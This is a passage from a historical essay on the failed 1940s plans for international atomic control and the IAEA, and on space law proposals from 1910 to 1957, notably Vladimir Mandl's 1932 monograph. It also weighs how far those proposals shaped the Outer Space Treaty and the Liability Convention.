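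Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required large concessions. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July 1946, less than two weeks after Gromyko's speech. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. By the middle of 1946 the two sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

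An opposing view is that American choices were more to blame. Wallace thought a fairer sequence could have produced an agreement. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann considered Baruch's fight over the veto pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war whatever the voting rules. Bohr had wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed, when neither side had anything to give up. There is also some evidence that Soviet policy could change. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission to periodically inspect atomic plants, which would remain nationally owned. The Western members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission rejected this as too weak.

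These critics show that the Baruch Plan was a poor offer, but it is harder to show that Stalin would have accepted a better one. His spies had told him about the Manhattan Project well before Bohr met Churchill, so an official announcement in 1944 would have had limited value. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia. They acknowledge that historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. On the present evidence, more years of preparation could have removed errors such as denaturing, but probably not the conflict between the two governments.

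### Lilienthal's grand solution and the agency of 1957

Lilienthal became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American bomb programme in 1947. In lectures at Princeton in February 1963, four months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, he said that he and his colleagues had been following a myth. They had assumed that a weapon so new and so powerful needed an equally radical system of control. "Our obsession with the Atom drove us to seek a Grand Solution," he said. They had treated many separate problems of military and foreign policy as one problem that a single plan could settle.

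Zaidi objects that the proposals of the 1940s were more varied than Lilienthal remembered, and the differences between Bush's stages and Gromyko's ban support this. Lilienthal's criticism does fit his own report, a blueprint in which ownership, licensing and denaturing all depended on one another. Governments later found they could use some of its parts separately.

They did so after giving up on the original aim. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes how interest in control fell after the Soviet rejection. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, American officials began to worry about when it would have enough bombs to cripple the United States. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest arrangement to the UN. The nuclear powers would donate uranium to an international agency, which would lend it out for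 medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower privately hoped that equal donations would use up a larger share of the Soviet Union's smaller stock.

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. Its founders kept the idea of an international body with its own technical staff, and they gave it inspectors who could enter plants, examine their designs and check their records. Its board could act by majority vote and report violations to the Security Council, where the great powers still had vetoes. The agency could stop helping an offender and ask for its materials back, but it had no air force and no power to punish anyone.

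The founders dropped the central feature of the 1946 plan, international ownership of the world's mines and enrichment plants, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs. At first the agency inspected only projects that it assisted or that governments chose to submit. Even so, India and other developing countries complained that they would have to accept inspectors while the nuclear powers would not.

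At least one person, Isidor Rabi, directly connects the two efforts. Rabi, who was Fermi's colleague at Columbia in 1939, discussed international control with Oppenheimer in the winter of 1945–46, shortly before Oppenheimer worked on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. In August 1955 Rabi spoke for the United States at the opening of six-power talks in Geneva on the proposed agency. His involvement is evidence that the later effort drew on the earlier one, but inspection was so familiar by then that the agency would probably have had inspectors without him.

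The agency's later safeguards most resemble the bookkeeping that Franck's committee suggested. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors measure only 530, the plant has to explain whether the missing 20 kilograms were mismeasured, lost as waste or stolen. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, members without nuclear weapons had to accept such accounting for all their nuclear material.

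Lilienthal's consultants had doubted that inspectors could police plants that governments ran themselves, and events in Iraq partly proved them right. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allowed regular inspections of the nuclear material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings next to those they had been visiting. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work.

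## Space law written before the first satellite, 1910–1957

Lawyers had far more time to think about spaceflight than Bohr or the Franck committee had to think about the bomb. Emile Laude, a Belgian barrister, published a three-page note on the subject in a Paris journal of aviation law in 1910, 47 years before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957. According to Doyle's *A Concise History of Space Law* (2010), Laude thought flight above the breathable air would need its own law. He suggested calling it the "Law of Space" but left its content to others. He also expected people to argue one day over who owned radio waves.

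V. A. Zarzar, a senior official in the Soviet aviation ministry, discussed the subject at a Moscow conference in 1926. By then, governments had settled the main dispute in air law. Before the First World War, many scholars wanted the air to be as free as the high seas. *Problems of High Altitude or Space Jurisdiction* contrasts the French jurist Paul Fauchille, who held this view, with the British jurist John Westlake, who favoured sovereignty. Military flying during the war decided the matter, and the Paris Convention of 1919 recognised each country's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. Zarzar accepted this rule but assumed that an international zone began at some greater height, which he declined to specify.

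### Mandl's analogies

Vladimir Mandl was a lawyer in Pilsen, Czechoslovakia, who held a pilot's licence and patented a rocket. In 1932 he published the first book on space law, a 48-page German monograph that NASA issued in English as *Outer Space Law* in 1984. He did not think he was writing too early, because rocket clubs were already collecting money and carrying out experiments that could hurt someone long before anybody left the Earth.

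Mandl first asked how a judge could decide spaceflight cases under the law of 1932. The German air traffic law covered machines meant for moving through the air, but for a spacecraft the air is mostly an obstacle. He concluded that the law did not apply, and that spaceflight was too different from aviation for a judge to read "spacecraft" wherever the law had "aircraft". Instead, he thought the judge should take each question separately and look for an existing rule about a similar situation, in air law or elsewhere.

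If a rocket had misfired in 1932 and destroyed a farmer's barn outside Berlin, the ordinary German rule would have required the farmer to prove that the rocketeer was careless. Mandl thought this would be almost impossible, since neither the public nor the courts knew how a careful rocketeer behaved. But legislators had already made the operators of railways, cars and aircraft pay for accidents that were not their fault. A rocket is also a powerful machine that endangers bystanders, so by analogy the rocketeer would have to pay for the barn unless the farmer had caused the accident.

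A prosecutor could not use the same reasoning, because German courts could punish only what a statute already made a crime. If the rocketeer ignored the air traffic rules on the way up, a court could not convict him of breaking them. But an expert might testify that following those rules was the safest course, which would help show that he had neglected his general duty of care.

Mandl wanted legislators to replace these analogies with a special law. A central authority would approve each launch and send an inspector to watch it. The operator would have to carry insurance and would owe unlimited compensation to outsiders, whoever was at fault. People on board had chosen the risk, so they could claim only for deliberate harm or gross negligence unless their contract provided otherwise. Mandl noted that Austria and Germany had passed new liability laws within three years of a train collision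 near Pilsen in 1868, and he hoped that space law would not need an accident to get started.

### Above the air

Mandl answered Zarzar's question by asking why countries have sovereignty over the air. People on the ground breathe it, and enemies can attack through it, so he regarded the air as an accessory of the land below. Winds constantly mix its layers, so a country's claim had to cover the full height of the atmosphere. This connection with the ground ends above the atmosphere, and Mandl concluded that sovereignty ends there too.

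The argument from breathing supports this limit, but the argument from danger does not, because an enemy can also attack from above the air. Mandl also gave no altitude, and since the atmosphere thins gradually over hundreds of kilometres, his rule was less precise than it sounded.

He wanted the law of a spacecraft's home country to govern events on board beyond the limit. The nationality of the owner, or of most of the co-owners, would determine that country. The captain would command the crew and could punish them.

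Mandl expected governments to pay for spaceflight mainly for military reasons. He thought armies would use spacecraft "without anybody seriously thinking of excluding" them from war, and that free space could become a battlefield for anyone. He predicted that such weapons would strike distant places at terrifying speed, but would be inaccurate and too expensive to build in large numbers. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 was fast, inaccurate and expensive, as he had predicted, but Germany still built enough to fire more than 3,000.

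Later admirers have sometimes made Mandl seem more modern than he was, a habit Skinner complained of among historians of political thought. Hobe (2011), in a survey of early German writings that begins with *Vladimír Mandl*, says he opposed the use of spacecraft in war, which is the reverse of what he wrote. Doyle (1997), in *Concepts of Space Law Before Sputnik*, credits him with the view that space stations will need international administration. But in the NASA translation, Mandl puts stations so far in the future that the question of administering them does not arise.

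### Citizens who can leave

Mandl's boldest prediction was that spaceflight would undermine the authority of governments. He assumed that space travel would eventually become cheap and that people would settle on other worlds. A settler would legally remain a citizen, but no government on Earth could force him to obey. Mandl followed the common view that a rule is law only if an organised power can enforce it. Once anybody could escape enforcement by leaving, he argued, governments would lose their authority even over people who stayed.

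The state would then become something like a club. Members would agree to its rules by contract and could leave. Two states could exist in the same place because neither would need a territory. People might join one association for defence, another for policing and a third for settling disputes. Mandl compared this with international law, in which governments agree on rules without a ruler above them. He thought international law was the law of the future, though most jurists considered it less developed than national law.

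This does not follow as easily as he supposed. Settlers who depended on Earth for spare parts or medicine would still have a reason to obey, and a colony could set up its own police. People on Earth could already emigrate to thinly governed places, yet strong states had survived. Since nobody has settled another world, the prediction remains untested.

### What Mandl could know about rockets

Mandl knew the rocket literature well. He cited the American physicist Robert Goddard's estimate that lifting one kilogram out of the Earth's gravity would take 602 kilograms of fuel, and he expected any space launch to be colossally expensive. His expectation was sound, since the rocket that launched the 84-kilogram Sputnik weighed about 267 tonnes.

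Mandl believed that engineers could reach the Moon and return with more powerful versions of existing machines. To reach the planets, he thought they would need an average speed of about 100 kilometres a second, because each traveller would use up to 12 kilograms of supplies a day. At that speed a spacecraft could cover the shortest distance to Mars in a week, using 84 kilograms of supplies per person. Spacecraft have taken about seven months, which at his rate would require some 2.5 tonnes per traveller. He knew that slower, curved routes would save fuel, but doubted that anyone could fly them soon.

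His most important mistake was to overlook satellites. He pictured rare expeditions that would go up and come down, each with its own approval, so he thought spacecraft would not need registration marks, logbooks, a home port or special traffic rules. Companies and governments now operate thousands of satellites, so he was wrong about all of these except perhaps the port. A satellite also crosses many countries every day, so permission to fly over them matters much more than it does for a rocket that rises above its own launch site.

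Mandl's main rules, on sovereignty, compensation and jurisdiction, would make sense for almost any engine or destination. To write them, he needed to know only that a spacecraft would leave the air, might fall on people and would sometimes carry a crew.

### How high sovereignty reaches

In 1933 Y. A. Korovin, a Soviet jurist, told a conference in Leningrad that height made no difference to a country's rights. He was discussing balloons in the stratosphere, from which a crew could take photographs, drop bombs or smuggle goods. He argued that a country had the right to protect itself by anything from seizing the crew to reprisals. Korovin started from the danger of attack, which Mandl had treated as only one of several reasons for sovereignty.

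Arthur C. Clarke, the English science writer, explained in 1946 that sovereignty could not extend upward forever because, as the Earth turned, every country would lay claim to a large part of the universe each day. If a country on the equator were 1,000 kilometres wide and its borders continued straight up, they would be about 60,000 kilometres apart at the distance of the Moon. When the Moon passed overhead, it would belong to that country for about 37 minutes and then to the next one.

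John Cobb Cooper, an American expert on air law, first raised the question in December 1948 as a puzzle for officers at the US Naval War College. Country A fires missiles at country C, and they pass over neutral country B above the airspace, too high for B to stop them. Has A violated B's neutrality? Doyle found no record of an answer. In 1951 Cooper proposed that sovereignty should extend as far as the Earth's gravitational influence. But gravity weakens with distance and has no particular height at which it stops. It also holds the Moon in orbit, so his limit would have put every satellite inside some country's territory.

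By the early 1950s writers had better information about rockets. An American rocket had climbed nearly 400 kilometres in 1949. Alex Meyer, who directed the air law institute at Cologne, suggested in 1952 setting the boundary 200 to 300 kilometres above sea level. Sputnik's orbit ranged from about 215 to 940 kilometres, so the satellite would have stayed above a 200-kilometre boundary but dipped below a 300-kilometre one.

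| Writer | Limit of sovereignty | What it would have meant for Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Mandl, 1932 | The top of the air | Unclear, because the air has no sharp top |
| Korovin, 1933 | None that would prevent self-defence | Any country that felt threatened could act against it |
| Cooper, 1951 | The Earth's gravitational influence | Always in some country's territory |
| Meyer, 1952 | 200 to 300 kilometres | Free at 200 kilometres, but partly in national airspace at 300 |

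The treaties did not settle the question because they did not define "airspace". Lyon explains in *Space Vehicles, Satellites, and the Law* that the word could be read to cover all the space that people can use. He adds that the early debate had no state practice or official statements to guide it. Tang later found suggestions ranging from "as low as possible" to sixty thousand miles. With so many suggestions, one was likely to come close to whatever governments eventually chose, much as several of the imaginary writers on rainmaking would have picked thirty days.

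A little state practice existed before the first satellite. In 1950 Britain agreed to let American test missiles pass through the airspace of the Bahamas, apparently the first agreement of its kind. At the end of July 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union announced plans to launch scientific satellites, and no country objected to their passing overhead. A British writer, M. Aaronson, proposed a conference to define airspace before the launches, but governments ignored him.

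Andrew Haley, an American lawyer active in the rocket societies, thought that the scientists had succeeded where lawyers might have failed. Governments' silence suggested that they would tolerate scientific satellites. It was weaker evidence that they would tolerate spy satellites or weapons, which nobody had asked them to accept.

### Who may own the Moon

Mandl thought countries were unlikely to divide up the planets soon, since none could occupy one. By the late 1940s other writers wanted to rule out such claims in advance. R. A. Smith, a British engineer, wrote in 1949 that the Moon did not belong to the United States and was "the common heritage of man".

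In a 1951 talk at the Hayden Planetarium in New York, Oscar Schachter, a senior lawyer at the United Nations, compared the Moon with undiscovered parts of Antarctica and used the Roman term *res nullius*, a thing without an owner. Under Roman law, the first person to take such a thing could keep it, so the term alone would not protect the Moon. Schachter proposed leaving space and the Moon free for everyone to use, like the high seas, with special rules from the United Nations where necessary.

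Wilfred Jenks, a British international lawyer, preferred to give the United Nations sovereignty over unoccupied land on the Moon and planets. He thought the General Assembly could make laws for space and the UN might govern settlements directly. Governments would have had to accept a world body as the Moon's ruler, whereas Schachter wanted them only to leave it unclaimed. Jenks published his proposal in January 1956, ten years after the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed international control on a similar scale. He admitted that the military importance of space could make such an authority very hard to create.

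### War, radio and rescue

Most of these writers had seen a world war since Mandl's book appeared, and several rejected his acceptance of war in space. Meyer wanted a treaty prohibiting the use of force there. Joseph Kroell, writing in French in 1953, would have banned even preparatory studies. Schachter expected people to demand a ban on military use.

Others doubted that a ban would work. Myres McDougal, an American law professor, and Chester Ward, a US Navy admiral, said in 1956 that a country would shoot down any craft it found threatening and could reach. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had already described a station with cameras that could observe the whole Earth, including countries behind the Iron Curtain. His example made it hard to separate peaceful from military use, because the same photographs could serve a mapmaker or a general.

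The discussion of radio was more practical. In April 1954 George Sterling, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, told American rocket engineers that spacecraft would need clear channels for tracking and data. No international agreement had set aside suitable frequencies, and he wanted countries to promise not to jam them. Haley pointed out that the International Telecommunication Union, which already coordinated radio between countries, could do much of the work. Radio therefore didn't need a new institution like the one Jenks invented for the Moon. The American government still made no major effort to raise the matter internationally at the time.

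Mandl proposed requiring people to help a spacecraft in distress. Landowners could claim compensation for damage from an emergency landing but could not stop the spacecraft's owner from removing it. In 1956 Carlo Musto suggested that every country should protect foreign crews and release them at once, provided that they went through customs and the victims of any damage received fair payment. A special commission in each country would assess the damage. Korovin's claim that a country could seize the crew was very different, but he was thinking of spies and Musto of explorers.

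### Who read whom

Doyle found in a 1997 survey that almost nobody who wrote on space law before 1950 cited earlier work in another language. Mandl, the main exception, had read Laude's 1910 note and rejected its French term *droit éthéré*, or "law of the ether", because physicists doubted that the ether existed.

Mandl wrote the book in German to reach more readers, but he had great trouble finding a publisher and asked Willy Ley, a well-known German writer on rockets, for help. A German firm eventually printed 500 copies at Mandl's expense. *The Life and Work of Professor Vladimir Mandl* (Kopal, 2010) reports that only about 25 sold. German occupiers closed the Czech universities in 1939, which ended his teaching, and he died in January 1941, aged 41. *Vladimir Mandl* (Doyle, 2023) explains that the book became rare because the war destroyed many libraries. Doyle obtained the first of the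 two English translations in 1978.

Mandl called for new legislation throughout the second half of his book. Doyle therefore has good reason to reject Ley's later recollection that the book was chiefly an attempt to show that existing laws covered most of the problems of spaceflight. But Ley's summary fits much of the first half, where Mandl found the existing rules on civil and criminal responsibility almost entirely adequate.

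Rocket societies held their first international congress in Paris in 1950. Doyle credits these yearly meetings with ending the isolation between scholars who wrote in different languages. The best evidence is Meyer's paper at the 1952 Stuttgart congress, which used English, French and German sources. Meyer knew Mandl's book and agreed with much of it. In 1953, Prince Welf Heinrich of Hanover completed the first doctoral dissertation on space law, at Göttingen, and cited Mandl, Meyer, Cooper and Schachter. Cooper's 1951 lecture soon appeared in French and German translation. By April 1956, Cooper's *Legal Problems of Upper Space* cited the article Jenks had published that January.

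At least one chain of readers therefore runs from Laude through Mandl to the lawyers of the 1950s. But Clarke, writing in English, also concluded that sovereignty must end somewhere, apparently without having read Mandl, and the Earth's rotation makes the point fairly obvious once somebody raises it. Mandl's detailed work on compensation was harder to duplicate. In 1956 the American scholar Quincy Wright merely urged countries to settle the question of damage early.

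The barriers lasted longer than Doyle suggests. Schachter cited only English-language writers in his 1951 talk, and the Soviet Union joined the federation that ran the congresses only after the satellite announcements of 1955. At the Rome congress in 1956, Haley complained that lawyers still could not get one another's papers. He later came across the Prince of Hanover's dissertation and arranged for the two of them to lecture on space law across the United States. They began in November 1957, a month after Sputnik.

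## What the space treaties took from the early writers, 1957–2026

Sputnik 1 passed over most of the world's countries in its first few days, and none of their governments objected to it or to the research satellites that soon followed. Governments can create binding international law without a treaty if they behave in a certain way and accept it as lawful, and by about 1960 most lawyers thought free passage above the air had become law in this way. Mandl, Korovin and Cooper had disagreed about whether a country could forbid these flights, and governments settled the question by their conduct, without holding a conference.

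### Satellites and balloons

In February 1955 a panel of scientists secretly advised President Eisenhower to launch a small research satellite, which would set a precedent for spy satellites flying over other countries. The Soviet Union launched first, but its satellite set the same precedent. When officers rushed to ask General Curtis LeMay, the vice chief of staff of the US Air Force, whether to protest, he replied, "We were going to orbit their country weren't we?"

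Governments had earlier been less relaxed about overflight. In early 1956 the U.S. Air Force released 516 balloons with automatic cameras to drift across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government, which then claimed sovereignty to any height, protested and put some of the balloons on display. After Sputnik, it argued for a while that the satellite had not flown over other countries, because they had turned underneath it.

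Spy satellites took longer to win acceptance. In 1962 the Soviet Union wanted the UN to declare them unlawful, but it dropped the demand in 1963, when it had spy satellites of its own.

The outcome matched Mandl's view that sovereignty ends above the air, but LeMay's reason was much simpler. A government that wanted to fly satellites over its rivals had to accept their satellites overhead.

### Rules at once or facts first

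Cooper had tried to get a treaty before any satellite flew. In April 1956 he wrote to the head of the committee that set American policy on international air law. He argued that a country about to launch satellites could hardly object to anyone else's, and should say so. The Air Force's lawyers studied his proposal for a convention and opposed it. Major Hamilton DeSaussure, who had been one of Cooper's first students at McGill University in Montreal, drafted their opinion that formal rules would hamper military research and that practice would produce more realistic rules than the theories of statesmen and jurists. That June, American delegates kept the subject off the work programme of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Officials had therefore taken notice of Cooper's work, and its immediate effect was to make them organise against it.

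The dispute grew after Sputnik. According to Buono's (2025) history of American space diplomacy, *The Province of All Mankind*, many lawyers thought governments had failed to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s because the law lagged behind the technology. They feared that rockets would soon carry the two great powers past "a point of no return".

*Law's Empire and the Final Frontier* (Beebe, 1999) quotes two of the strongest advocates of early rules. Maxwell Cohen, a Canadian, pointed out that seafaring countries had taken two or three hundred years to produce five or six main principles for the high seas, and thought space travel would not allow such a delay. William Hyman, a New York lawyer, blamed the lack of space law on "sheer cowardice" in his profession.

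Others wanted to wait for facts. Chester Ward, the Navy's chief lawyer, said it would be futile to draw up a highway code without knowing how modern cars perform. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, thought hurried rules would cause quarrels, and governments were already tolerating satellites overhead. John Johnson, NASA's lawyer, told Congress in March 1959 that eminent scholars had revised their recommendations several times in a few years, which suggested it was too soon to settle anything for good. Myres McDougal and his colleague Leon Lipson predicted a series of agreements on particular subjects, as governments learned what they could trust one another to do. They neither expected nor wanted a general code.

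McDougal and Lipson made the better forecast. Governments did agree on a general treaty in 1967, but it was short, and they dealt with rescue, damage and registration separately over the next eight years. Waiting had worked for satellites because both powers wanted the same thing, but it was riskier for claims to the Moon, since a country that already had a base there would have had something to give up.

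The comparison with the atomic bomb was weaker than the lawyers thought, because earlier rules would not have removed the conflict that made the 1946 talks fail.

### The Declaration of 1963 and the treaty of 1967

The UN General Assembly created a temporary committee on outer space in December 1958. The Soviet Union boycotted it, complaining that the Americans had too many allies among its eighteen members. In *The exclusive making of space law*, Van Eijk (2025) uses diplomatic archives to show how few people wrote the rules. The American delegation arrived in 1959 with a draft of the committee's report, and a working group of four friendly countries approved it within twelve days. The committee decided that setting the upper limit of airspace was not urgent, which was what the US Air Force wanted.

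In December 1961 the General Assembly resolved that no country could claim space or the Moon. The Soviet Union joined the work of the UN's space committee the next year, and from then on it and the United States usually agreed in private before consulting anyone else. In 1963 they spent six months negotiating a Declaration of Legal Principles and agreed to resist amendments, although Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, then told the UN that the text came from "public debate on a floodlit stage".

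The Declaration allowed private companies to operate in space if their governments authorised and supervised them and took responsibility for what they did. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to allow only governments in space, and the United States, which had just created a company, Comsat, to run communications satellites.

A declaration does not bind governments as a treaty does, and in February 1966 a Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May, and the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American negotiators, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on about 80 per cent of the treaty. Buono explains that both had copied from the resolutions of 1961 to 1963 and from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, sometimes word for word.

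Two disagreements held up the talks. The Americans wanted to inspect any base on the Moon at any time, while the Soviet negotiators would allow only reciprocal visits. The Soviet Union also demanded that any country with an American satellite-tracking station offer the Soviets the same facilities. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected strongly. In September the Soviet Union dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with reasonable notice.

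The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 27 January 1967, leaves space free for all countries to explore and forbids national claims to any part of it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on the Moon.

Most countries had little part in writing these rules. From 1961 to 1973 the committee had 28 members, and the two powers often called or moved its meetings at short notice. In 1962 Chad's ambassador to Washington had to represent his country alone at a meeting on space science in Geneva, and left two weeks early because he was needed elsewhere. Chad missed all the committee's meetings on the treaty in 1966. That July the Indian delegate, Krishna Rao, wrote a complete draft treaty, but a Lebanese colleague persuaded him not to submit it, and no copy has been found. Most UN members first saw the finished text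 in the *New York Times*, ten days before they voted for it.

Buono gives the poorer countries more credit. Brazil, for example, got a promise that exploration would benefit all countries moved from the preamble into the first article, where it had legal force. But it was so vague that lawyers still disagree about whether it requires a space power to share money, technology or only data. India wanted to ban conventional weapons in space as well as nuclear ones, but failed.

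Critics said the treaty forbade only what neither power wanted to do. The historian Walter McDougall called its attempt to keep weapons out of space "all show and no substance". Soviet behaviour supports him. Two days before signing, the Soviet Union successfully tested a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead partway round the Earth and strike the United States from the south. The American defence secretary decided that the missile did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. Soviet tests stopped in 1971, but a Russian military report of 1991 attributed the slowdown to America's lack of effective missile defences.

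The ban on claiming the Moon had a more visible effect. In 1969 Congress required American crews to plant only the American flag there, but stated in the same law that the flag was a symbolic gesture, not a territorial claim.

### Paying for the barn

Under the 1967 treaty, a country that launches a spacecraft is liable for the damage it does to other countries. Negotiators spent several more years arguing over whether to cap compensation, whose law would determine the amount, and whether a panel's decision should be binding. The Liability Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, sets no cap and makes the panel's decisions binding only if both sides agree.

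If a Soviet satellite falls on a barn in Canada, the Liability Convention lets the Canadian government claim the cost of the damage from the Soviet Union without proving fault. Canada has to prove fault if the satellite instead hits a Canadian satellite in orbit. The convention doesn't cover a Soviet farmer whose barn is hit, so the farmer has to rely on Soviet law.

In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada asked for about six million Canadian dollars in compensation. In 1981 it accepted three million, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

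Mandl had proposed a very similar rule forty years earlier, but he would have made the operator pay instead of the launching country. The convention also excludes claims by foreigners taking part in the flight, much as Mandl would have limited claims by people on board.

The negotiators had more recent models than Mandl. Under the Rome Convention of 1952, aircraft operators had to pay, up to a limit, for damage on the ground even without proof of fault. Treaties of 1960 and 1963 placed similar duties on the operators of nuclear plants. Anyone who started from these treaties and removed the limit would have come close to Mandl's rule without having heard of him.

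### Influence or resemblance

The table sets nine early proposals beside what governments later did. It names the earliest author known to have made each proposal.

| Proposal | First author | Later rule | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sovereignty above the air | Zarzar, 1926 | Custom from 1957, then the 1967 treaty | Adopted after practice had settled it |
| Damage on the ground paid for without proof of fault | Mandl, 1932 | Liability Convention, 1972 | Adopted, but countries pay instead of operators |
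| Home country's law on board | Mandl, 1932 | 1967 treaty | Adopted, but registration decides the country instead of the owner's nationality |
| No national claims to the Moon | Smith, 1949 | UN resolution of 1961, then the 1967 treaty | Adopted |
| Upper limit of airspace at a fixed height | Meyer, 1952 | None | Still undecided |
| No use of force in space | Meyer, 1952 | 1967 treaty | Adopted only for nuclear weapons in orbit and military activity on the Moon |
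| Radio channels reserved for spacecraft | Sterling, 1954 | International Telecommunication Union, 1959 and 1963 | Adopted |
| Protection and return of foreign crews | Musto, 1956 | 1967 treaty and Rescue Agreement, 1968 | Adopted without his conditions about customs and payment |
| United Nations sovereignty over the Moon | Jenks, 1956 | None | Not adopted |

Governments adopted six of the nine proposals more or less unchanged, so the early writers anticipated the treaties well. Doyle goes a little further and writes that after Sputnik the early concepts "began to be considered for inclusion" in a new body of law. This modest claim is probably true, but it leaves open whether the treaties' drafters got these concepts from the early writers.

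Most of the rules in the space treaties had a nearer source than the early writers. Ships have long been subject to their home country's law, and sailors have long had a duty to rescue one another. The ban on claiming the Moon resembles the Antarctic Treaty. Schachter compared the Moon with Antarctica in 1951, eight years before that treaty, but the State Department had already suggested an international arrangement for Antarctica in August 1948, so he and the later diplomats could have drawn on the same source.

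Peterson (1997), in *The use of analogies in developing outer space law*, uses space law to study how ideas affect governments when they start cooperating in a new area. Analogies help to explain why so many lawyers agreed without reading one another. They had only a few shared places to compare with space, mainly the high seas, the air and Antarctica, and any international lawyer already knew the rules for each. A delegate in 1963 could therefore reach Schachter's conclusion simply by comparing space with the sea.

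Airspace is a better test of whether the early writers set the agenda for the treaties. They gave more attention to its upper limit than to any other subject, but the treaties do not set one. According to Koroma (2011), governments have never agreed on a legal definition of outer space because the technology kept changing and they feared that a definition would restrict what they could do there. In 1976 seven countries on the equator claimed the orbit 36,000 kilometres above them, where a satellite stays over one spot. Other governments did not accept the claim, but they still did not fix a boundary.

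There is direct evidence that some officials had access to the early texts. In December 1958, the staff of a Senate committee compiled articles on space law at the request of its chairman, Lyndon Johnson, who as president proposed the treaty in 1966. Doyle notes that another collection, compiled for Congress in 1961, reprinted Alex Meyer's 1952 paper. Meyer's ideas were therefore easy to find in Washington, but this does not show that they persuaded anyone. His main point was a ban on the use of force, and the American negotiators settled for much less.

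Schachter was still a UN lawyer in 1959, and van Eijk reports that a note he wrote is the only record of the four-country group that approved the American draft. His presence counts as uptake if he influenced the group, but he had little room to do so because the Americans had already written the draft.

Buono argues more broadly that the treaty was the product of a culture in which novelists and rocket enthusiasts, as well as lawyers, had imagined space as a place for peace since the 1930s. He is probably right that this made the treaty easier to praise and harder to vote against, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. But such a culture could not make the two powers give up anything they wanted, as India discovered. The treaty would probably contain the same main rules if Mandl, Meyer and Cooper had never written about space.

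### Zones, codes and aliens

After Sputnik, lawyers wrote far more about space than governments could use. In June 1958 Nicholas Katzenbach, a law professor who later became US attorney general, joked that his colleagues had already explored the Moon and Mars and that "by comparison the scientists are barely off the ground."

Much of this work was about where to draw boundaries. Arnold Knauth proposed as many as ten zones, the last of which began beyond the Moon and had no outer limit. Hyman wanted a buffer zone called Neutralia between airspace and outer space. Others picked a height as the boundary. Lawyers also compiled long outlines of every legal problem that space travel might cause.

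Beebe argues that such writing was only incidentally about space. After Sputnik, Americans looked to scientists for leadership, and lawyers worried about losing their standing. Scientists had put satellites in orbit without asking whether it was legal. In January 1958 Senator Kenneth Keating told the New York State Bar that lawyers had to choose "between greatness—and oblivion". Beebe suggests that the profession divided space into zones and drafted codes for it to reassure itself that lawyers would still be needed.

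The lawyers also believed exaggerated forecasts of colonies and industries in space within a few years, although the physicist James Van Allen told Congress that he put no faith in about 99 per cent of what people wrote about space exploration.

Beebe's explanation fits the many articles published after 1957 much better than it fits earlier work. Mandl paid to print his own book when few lawyers felt threatened by rockets. A selfish motive also does not make a rule useless. Cohen and Hyman may have wanted more work for lawyers, but they were right that governments would need rules before people landed on the Moon.

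Governments could not use Hyman's own draft, the Magna Carta of Space. Issued by the Inter-American Bar Association in February 1961, it declared space the common property of all people and banned war there forever. Hyman sent it to the UN in May. According to Buono, other space lawyers did not take it seriously because its terms were absolute. The ban on national claims passed easily that December because governments were agreeing only to refrain from something none of them had yet done.

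Andrew Haley went furthest from anything a government needed. In the mid-1950s he invented "metalaw", a set of rules for dealing with intelligent beings from other planets. Ordinary morality tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Haley thought this might kill an alien, since a creature adapted to another planet could find human hospitality fatal, so he held that people must treat aliens as the aliens wish. He set four conditions:

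- Before landing on a planet that may have life, astronauts must have good reason to believe they will do no harm.
- They must wait for an invitation.
- They must decontaminate themselves before landing and again before returning to Earth.
- They must keep lines of communication open.

Haley applied the duty to leave aliens alone even to an amoeba, which could not invite anyone. He thought it would be better to destroy mankind than to break this rule. His main evidence was the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru and the treatment of Native Americans. He thought ordinary law served the powerful, and feared it would produce the same results in space. Beebe finds that several Latin American lawyers shared this interest in alien rights and used it to criticise the colonial origins of international law.

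Metalaw, a theory of alien rights, may yet find a use, since nobody has met an alien. Its rule on decontamination has a counterpart in the 1967 treaty, which requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and planets. But biologists had warned by 1958 that microbes from Earth could ruin the search for life elsewhere. Scientists drew up the practical standards, and their reasons for wanting clean spacecraft did not depend on metalaw.

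### Who may sell the Moon's ice

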